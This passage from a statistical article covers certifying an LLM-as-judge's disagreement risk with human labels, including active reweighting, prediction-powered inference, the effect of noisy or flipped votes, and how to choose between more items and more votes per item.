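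Reweighting removes this bias. Each pair x gets a labelling probability q(x), which has to be above zero, and the company draws at random whether to label it. A disagreement on a labelled pair counts as 1/q(x), and an unlabelled pair counts as zero. A disagreement on a pair with a one-in-five chance of being labelled therefore counts as five. On average, the weights cancel the unequal chances:

$$E\Big[\frac{A}{q(x)}\,L\Big]=E[L],$$

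where A is 1 if the company labels the pair and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 for a disagreement.

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, put these weighted losses into the betting test. The gambler can still check her money after every item, but she has to make smaller bets, because a single weighted loss can now be much larger than 1. They also work out which probabilities are best. When the company has good predictions of each item's loss, q(x) should be proportional to the standard deviation of the loss for that item. For a pair on which the judge has a probability p of disagreeing with people, that is

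$$q(x)\;\propto\;\sqrt{p(1-p)} .$$

Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 2% of the more confident half of its accepted verdicts and on 10% of the other half. The standard deviations of disagreement in the two halves are 0.14 and 0.30, so the less confident half should get about twice as many labels. With 300 labels, this lowers the standard error of the estimated risk from 1.37 to 1.27 percentage points. Alternatively, the company could keep the original standard error with about 14% fewer labels. It would have to know the two disagreement rates in advance to gain that much.

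Reweighting would also rule out the exact test, because weighted losses are no longer zeros and ones. For agree/disagree labels, the betting bound is about as tight as Hoeffding–Bentkus, which needed about 340 accepted items where the exact test needed 214. Reweighting therefore probably loses more than it gains here. It is more useful for graded ratings, where the exact test isn't available anyway, or when the risk varies a lot from item to item.

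Xu and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on ImageNet, labelling 30% of items on average, with a 10% risk limit and 95% confidence. They compared it with labelling every item and with labelling a random 30%. For the same number of labels, choosing items by the model's probabilities got closer to the best safe setting than either alternative. They show this in plots but don't say how many fewer labels the method needs. Their guarantee assumes that the risk changes in only one direction as the setting loosens, which isn't always true of a judge's disagreement risk.

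### Can a second model replace some of the labels?

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with a model's predictions on many unlabelled items. A second model predicts the human label for each accepted pair. Write L̃ for the predicted loss, which is 1 if the judge disagrees with the second model. The estimated risk is the average predicted loss on N unlabelled pairs, plus a correction from the n labelled ones:

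$$\hat r_{PP}=\frac1N\sum_{j}\tilde L_j+\frac1n\sum_{i}\big(L_i-\tilde L_i\big).$$

The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor. The variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde L)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L-\tilde L)}{n}.$$

With many unlabelled pairs the first term nearly vanishes, so the method saves labels if L − L̃ varies less than L does.

For a judge that chooses between two answers, this condition is hard to meet. L and L̃ differ exactly when the second model disagrees with people, so the second model has to agree with people more often than the judge does on the pairs where the judge is most confident. Suppose the judge is wrong on 6% of accepted pairs, the second model is wrong on 15%, and both are wrong on 4%. The variance of L is then about 0.056 and that of L − L̃ is about 0.145, so the company would need more than twice as many labels as it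 would without the second model.

If the second model is that good, the company would usually do better to make it the judge, unless it is affordable to run on ten thousand pairs but too expensive to run on a million. The company could also use the judge's own confidence to predict the chance of a disagreement, but in the example with rates of 2% and 10%, even knowing these chances exactly would save only about 3% of the labels.

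In *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Einbinder, Ringel and Romano turn the estimate into a certificate in two ways. Their general method divides the unlabelled items into n blocks and adds the average predicted loss of one block to each labelled item's correction. The betting bound then applies to the resulting n independent numbers, which lie between −1 and 2. The other method, for losses of 0 or 1, counts only the errors that the second model missed and ignores its false alarms. Both parts of the sum are then yes/no rates, so each gets an exact bound, and δ is split between the two bounds.

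For an AI judge, the second method adds the rate at which the two models disagree to the rate at which both are wrong. Suppose the judge is wrong on 6% of the accepted pairs, an expensive second model is wrong on 2%, and both are wrong on 1.5%. The models then disagree on 5% of pairs, a rate that 10,000 unlabelled pairs can establish to within about half a point. The company needs labels only to show that both models are wrong on less than about 4.5% of pairs. At 90% confidence with 80% power, that takes about 160 labels instead of 214. If the expensive model were the judge, 40 labels would be enough.

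Einbinder and colleagues ran two experiments, neither on AI judges. In the first, they built lists of possible labels for ImageNet photographs, with at most a 15% chance of missing the right one and δ = 0.1. The predicted labels came from a classifier that was right 81% of the time. The method for 0/1 losses gave tighter results than using labels alone or the general method when the labelled set was small, such as 130 images. A third version, based on a normal approximation, was tighter still but missed its target in 18% of splits instead of 10%. The results improved when they replaced wrong predictions with correct ones, though dividing δ kept the results somewhat conservative even with perfect predictions.

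In the second experiment, a language model stopped reading film reviews early once it was confident whether they were positive. With 300 labels, the method for 0/1 losses usually let the model stop sooner than labels alone did, while the general method never let it stop early. With 4,000 labels, the general method let it stop sooner than labels alone did, and the method for 0/1 losses lost its advantage. Like those of Xu and colleagues, these results are shown in plots, without the number of labels saved.

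The ImageNet task also had the advantage that the predicted loss could never exceed the true loss, so ignoring the second model's own errors did not raise the bound. With a judge, every pair on which only the second model is wrong raises it.

### When a judge plus a few labels beats people alone

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng and colleagues certify that a model's failure rate, such as the share of its answers that are harmful, is below a limit. Their judge helps measure that rate and never abstains, so the result does not certify a confidence threshold.

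People label a small set of answers, and the judge labels the same set. From these, Feng and colleagues estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of failures it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers it wrongly flags. The judge then labels a much larger set. If the model's true failure rate were exactly α, the judge would flag a share

$$\alpha'=\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha$$

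of its answers. The model passes if the judge flags clearly less than that, with a margin for the uncertainty in both rates.

For large samples, they prove that this test has more power than the human labels alone exactly when

$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2>\frac{\alpha^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{R}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{1-R}}{R(1-R)},$$

where R is the model's true failure rate. The ratio of the right side to the left is roughly the share of the human labels still needed when judge labels are unlimited. The table applies it to judges that catch 90% of failures:

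| Limit α | True failure rate R | False positive rate | Human labels needed, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 2% | 73% |
| 10% | 6% | 5% | 137% |
| 25% | 20% | 5% | 53% |

A judge that wrongly flags 5% of good answers nearly halves the number of human labels needed when one answer in five is a failure. When failures are rare, the same judge increases the number needed, because nearly half of its flags are false alarms and a small error in the estimated false positive rate (FPR) outweighs the information its flags provide. With a 10% limit and a 6% failure rate, the break-even FPR, above which the judge increases the number of labels needed, is a little over 3%.

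Prediction-powered inference had more power than Feng and colleagues' own test in most of their experiments, but they argue that their test is still useful because it shows how good the judge is. In small samples, their test's chance of issuing a false certificate can exceed the stated level by a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. At a 6% failure rate, 100 human labels contain only about six failures for estimating the TPR.

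All of these methods treat the human label as the truth.

### How wrong labels use up the gap

The certificate concerns agreement with the majority choice, and a company that pays for one vote per pair gets a noisy version of that. Suppose each vote differs from the majority view with probability ε, at random. The company sees a disagreement when either the judge or the vote is wrong, but not when both are. The risk it observes is therefore

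$$r(1-\varepsilon)+(1-r)\,\varepsilon=r+\varepsilon(1-2r).$$

If the judge's true risk is 5% and 5% of votes are wrong, the judge appears to disagree with people 9.5% of the time. This shrinks the gap to a 10% limit from 5 percentage points to 0.5. At 90/90 with 80% power, the smaller gap raises the number of accepted items needed from 129 to about 16,000.

Errors of this kind don't invalidate the guarantee, because they make the judge look worse than it is. But labelling more items with one vote each doesn't average them out, as it would random errors in most surveys, because a wrong vote here nearly always adds a disagreement. The observed disagreement rate therefore settles at 9.5% however many items people label.

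More votes per item do help. With three independent votes, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3,$$

which is 0.7% when ε is 5%. The judge's observed risk is then about 5.7%, and 177 accepted items are enough. The third vote is necessary only when the first two differ, so this takes about 370 votes. The table gives the numbers for a judge with a 5% risk. The vote totals assume that the company stops asking about an item once one side has a majority.

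| Chance that a vote is wrong | Items with one vote | Items with a majority of three | Total votes | Items with a majority of five | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 202 | 131 | 260 | 129 | 390 |
| 2% | 347 | 136 | 280 | 129 | 400 |
| 5% | about 16,000 | 177 | 370 | 135 | 430 |
| 10% | impossible | 598 | 1,300 | 189 | 630 |

If labellers make errors 1% of the time, collecting one vote per item needs the fewest labels. If they make errors 10% of the time, single votes can't certify this judge, because it appears to disagree with people 14% of the time. The 10% row may be realistic for chatbot preferences, because in the sample of Chatbot Arena pairs that Jung and colleagues had several people label, about 10% of votes went against the majority even where the judge gave a verdict.

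Whether a pair gets another vote shouldn't depend on the judge's verdict. Asking for more votes only when the first vote disagrees with the judge saves labels, but it corrects only the wrong votes that count against the judge and leaves those that count in its favour. With 5% of votes wrong, a judge with a 10% risk would appear to have a risk of about 9.5%, and the certificate would no longer be valid.

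If the company knew ε, it could instead correct for wrong votes by raising the limit. With 5% of votes wrong, a true risk of 10% appears as 14%, so the company could test single votes against a 14% limit and would need only about 236 of them. But overestimating ε would set the limit too high. If only 2% of votes are wrong, a judge with a true risk of 12.5% would meet the 14% limit.

### Errors on hard items

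People make more mistakes on close calls, which draw most of the dissenting votes, while nearly everyone agrees on pairs where one answer is plainly better. AI judges also tend to go wrong on close calls, and both patterns affect how many labels are needed.

Suppose 20% of the accepted pairs are hard. On these, the judge and each vote are wrong 25% of the time, independently. On the rest, they are never wrong. The overall error rate is still 5% for both votes and the judge. But a wrong vote often coincides with a wrong verdict, so the two match and the judge's error isn't counted. The observed risk with single votes is 7.5%, not 9.5%, and the company needs about 590 items instead of 16,000.

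Extra votes also help less than they do when errors are random. On a hard pair, a majority of three is still wrong 16% of the time, so the overall label error falls only from 5% to 3.1%. The company needs about 300 items, or about 620 votes at two or three per item. The large advantage that three votes have when errors are random therefore disappears in this example. If people are split about evenly on the hard pairs, more votes don't help at all.

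Errors shared by the judge and the labellers are more serious, because they can make the observed risk lower than the true risk. If both tend to prefer the longer answer even when it is worse, the wrong labels match the wrong verdicts, and the wrong verdicts go undetected. More votes from the same people don't fix this, because they share the preference. If the company only wants to certify agreement with people's choices, this doesn't count as an error and the certificate remains valid, but it doesn't show that those choices were right.

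### What flipped labels did to coverage

Badshah and colleagues tested random errors directly. They flipped a random share of the calibration labels, set the threshold with the *SCOPE* rule at a 10% limit, and measured the results against unflipped test labels, averaging over 500 splits. These are the coverages on MT-Bench:

| Judge | No labels flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
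| Qwen-7B | 24.8% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen-14B | 50.6% | 46.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen-32B | 50.6% | 23.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama-70B | 54.8% | 14.7% | 2.2% |

Flipping one label in twenty removed nearly three quarters of Llama-70B's coverage. The formula for observed risk predicts how strict the rule becomes. With 5% of labels flipped, a threshold appears to meet a 10% limit only if its true risk is at most

$$\frac{0.10-0.05}{1-2(0.05)}\approx5.6\%.$$

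Measured risks ranged from 4.6% to 5.6% across four judges and three benchmarks. With 10% of the labels flipped, only a threshold with no errors would appear to meet the limit, and the remaining coverage comes from samples that show fewer errors by chance.

Qwen-14B lost only 4 points of coverage at the 5% level. Its risk must rise steeply just before the limit, so halving the allowed risk reduces its coverage only slightly. Llama-70B's risk curve is much flatter there. A judge with a steep curve therefore loses less coverage both when labels contain errors and when labels are few.

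Badshah and colleagues consider lost coverage the right way for the method to fail, because the alternative is to accept unreliable verdicts. But they flipped labels uniformly, so the experiment doesn't test errors that cluster on hard pairs or errors that the judge also makes. The original labels also contain human errors, which may already cause some of the abstention in the "no labels flipped" column.

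### More items or more votes?

Studies of human evaluation differ on how to divide a fixed number of ratings among items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measures how often two runs of an evaluation rank the same systems in the same order. Rating documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) uses seven real datasets to simulate comparisons between two models. In these simulations, collecting more ratings on each of fewer items can reduce the total number of ratings needed for a reproducible result.

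*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that individual raters have habits that carry over from item to item. When its simulations included these habits, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. The total number of ratings needed also rose. These counts are far higher than anyone would use for a certificate, but a company should still spread the work over many people, because if the same three people label every pair, their habits don't average out.

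*AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for testing whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, is closer to the company's task. In its simulations, whether a good judge would pass was more predictable when each item had more votes. Tasks with few votes per item, or with only two possible labels, needed more items, and pairwise preference tasks often have both features.

None of these studies measures a certified threshold, so their ratios don't transfer directly. One noisy vote per item mostly adds variance to a ranking, and labelling more items can average that out. When certifying a threshold, the noise also raises the observed risk. This matters more when the label error is large relative to the gap between the true risk and the limit.

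Small budgets make the trade-off sharper. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), a study of regression with human and model labels, compares using 250 judgements to label 250 items once or 50 items five times. At 90/90, a test on 50 accepted items allows one disagreement, so a judge with a 5% risk passes only 28% of the time, even if the five votes always give the right answer. A test on 250 items with single votes allows 18 disagreements. The same judge then passes 66% of the time if 2% of votes are wrong, but only 13% of the time if 5% are wrong.

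A company can use its pilot to find out which case it is in, by getting two votes on each of 100 pairs. If errors are random, the two votes will differ on about 4 pairs when 2% of votes are wrong, and on nine or ten when 5% are. A few more votes on those pairs will suggest whether the errors were slips or close calls. Nearly all the new votes will go to one side after a slip, but they will stay divided on a close call. Paying for a third vote on every close call in the calibration set would therefore do little good.
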